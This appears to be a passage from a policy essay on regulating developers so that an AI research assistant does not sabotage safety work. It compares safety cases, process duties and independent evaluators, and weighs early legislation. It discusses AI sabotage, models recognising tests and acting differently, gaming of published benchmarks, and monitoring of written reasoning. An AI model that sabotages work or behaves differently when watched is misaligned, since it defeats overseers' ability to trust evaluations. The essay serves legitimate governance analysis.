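| Present a safety case | Before using the assistant, the developer must argue, with evidence, that the risk of sabotage is low enough | Support the easy claims at length and assume the hard ones |
| Admit independent evaluators | The developer must let outsiders test the assistant and report what they find | Allow a short visit, without access to the written reasoning |

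One advantage of a duty to achieve alignment is that it prescribes no method and covers failures nobody foresaw. However, a regulator could enforce it only after sabotage came to light, and a court that excused failures when reasonable effort had been made would be judging procedures rather than outcomes.

A process duty at least ensures that somebody looks for risks, and it is stronger if an inspector can ask what changed as a result. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulation require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. If 50 rounds of testing never delayed or changed the use of the assistant, that would be worth investigating, though the assistant may have been safe.

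Under a framework duty, the developer decides how much the clause requires. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU. OpenAI says the framework covers models used inside the company only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Whether such a framework covers a research assistant may therefore depend on how the developer defines those cases. A public framework can also understate what a company does. OpenAI, for example, says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements.

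Safety cases show more of the reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulation adopted the idea in 1965, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for advanced AI. One of the paper's four kinds of argument is that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. As models improve, that argument becomes more difficult to make, and developers then have to rely on claims about control or trustworthiness, which are harder to support.

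*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what those claims might look like. It concerns a model trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot false statements. For the research assistant, the paper's four claims would be that the assistant has become good at debating, that good debating means it is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. A developer could measure the first fairly easily, but the whole argument depends on research problems that were still open. A reviewer could at least see which claims lacked support, though a developer could still write 100 pages on the first claim and two on the second.

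Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They object that AI developers usually start the safety case when the model is finished, then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also run tests, but their argument rests mainly on design decisions made throughout development to reduce the risk of an accident. For the research assistant, a comparable case would begin before training and explain how the developer's choices of data and methods made sabotage less likely.

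That is a good standard, but engineers understand why a wing holds far better than why a model behaves honestly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method that checks the argument's logic and then combines confidence in its parts into confidence in the main claim. If the parts share weaknesses of the kind Bowkis and colleagues describe, combining them could make a case look much stronger than it is.

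Independent evaluators are less likely to overlook a weak argument out of self-interest, provided the developer does not control their access, their fee or what they publish. They can also report that they do not know. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. That was honest and useful, but the developer would still have satisfied a clause that only required it to admit evaluators. The clause would also have to specify what happens when evaluators cannot reach a conclusion, for example by barring the assistant from safety research until the developer adds human checks on its work.

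These forms can support one another. A safety case gives evaluators specific claims to test, and their access gives the developer a reason not to exaggerate. But if no available test can detect hidden sabotage, combining the forms will not provide one.

### Whether to legislate before the duty can be met

Some people want binding rules soon despite these problems. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety requirements and "meaningful action over policy perfection". He is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and rules based on existing practice would cost OpenAI less than they would cost a newcomer, though that does not make his argument wrong.

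The strongest argument for acting early is that a duty can create the expertise needed to meet it. Deng and colleagues found that even the expectation of regulation can lead companies to pay for this work. A duty to look for failures could also produce better tests. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic evaluation, and researchers would have more such examples if developers had to report near misses. Waiting until after a visible disaster to decide which rules are necessary would be a bad plan if the disaster were severe.

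The opposing argument is that an early law would fix weak proxies as the legal standard. Federal security rules kept password expiration after experts had turned against it. Tests of AI systems may go out of date faster because, as Chen and colleagues note, benchmarks need reworking as models become more capable. Feakins and colleagues object to an earlier proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system and its setting. A developer that has passed the official test may also find it harder to justify paying for research into whether the test works.

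Models' written reasoning illustrates how difficult the choice is. A law passed in early 2026 that required developers to monitor this reasoning would have relied on a method that became less dependable within months. A law requiring them to keep the reasoning monitorable might have given OpenAI a reason to delay Astra or train it differently. That law would have protected a useful source of evidence, but it might have continued to do so after a better one became available.

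Substantive compliance therefore depends heavily on whether officials can replace a test once it stops working. Deng and colleagues recommend laws with parts that regulators can revise, such as the annexes to the EU AI Act. Revision helps only if the regulator has staff who can recognize a bad test and enough independence to drop one that developers like.

The case for legislating early would be stronger if developers published unfavorable results, delayed models because of them, and funded research into new tests beyond those the law required. It would also be stronger if good scores on the required tests predicted good results on other tests and fewer incidents in use, and if regulators withdrew tests that predicted neither.

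Signs of symbolic compliance would include scores rising on the required tests while results elsewhere stayed the same, developers dropping tests the law did not mention, and developers copying approved wording from one safety case to the next. After an incident, a court might accept a passed test as proof of reasonable care without asking whether the test could have detected the problem.

A regulator could collect some of this evidence by keeping a set of tests that developers never see, as Chen and colleagues did with their agents. If a model did much better on the published tests than on the hidden ones, the developer probably trained it for the published tests. Similar scores would be more reassuring, but less so if the model could recognize both sets as tests.
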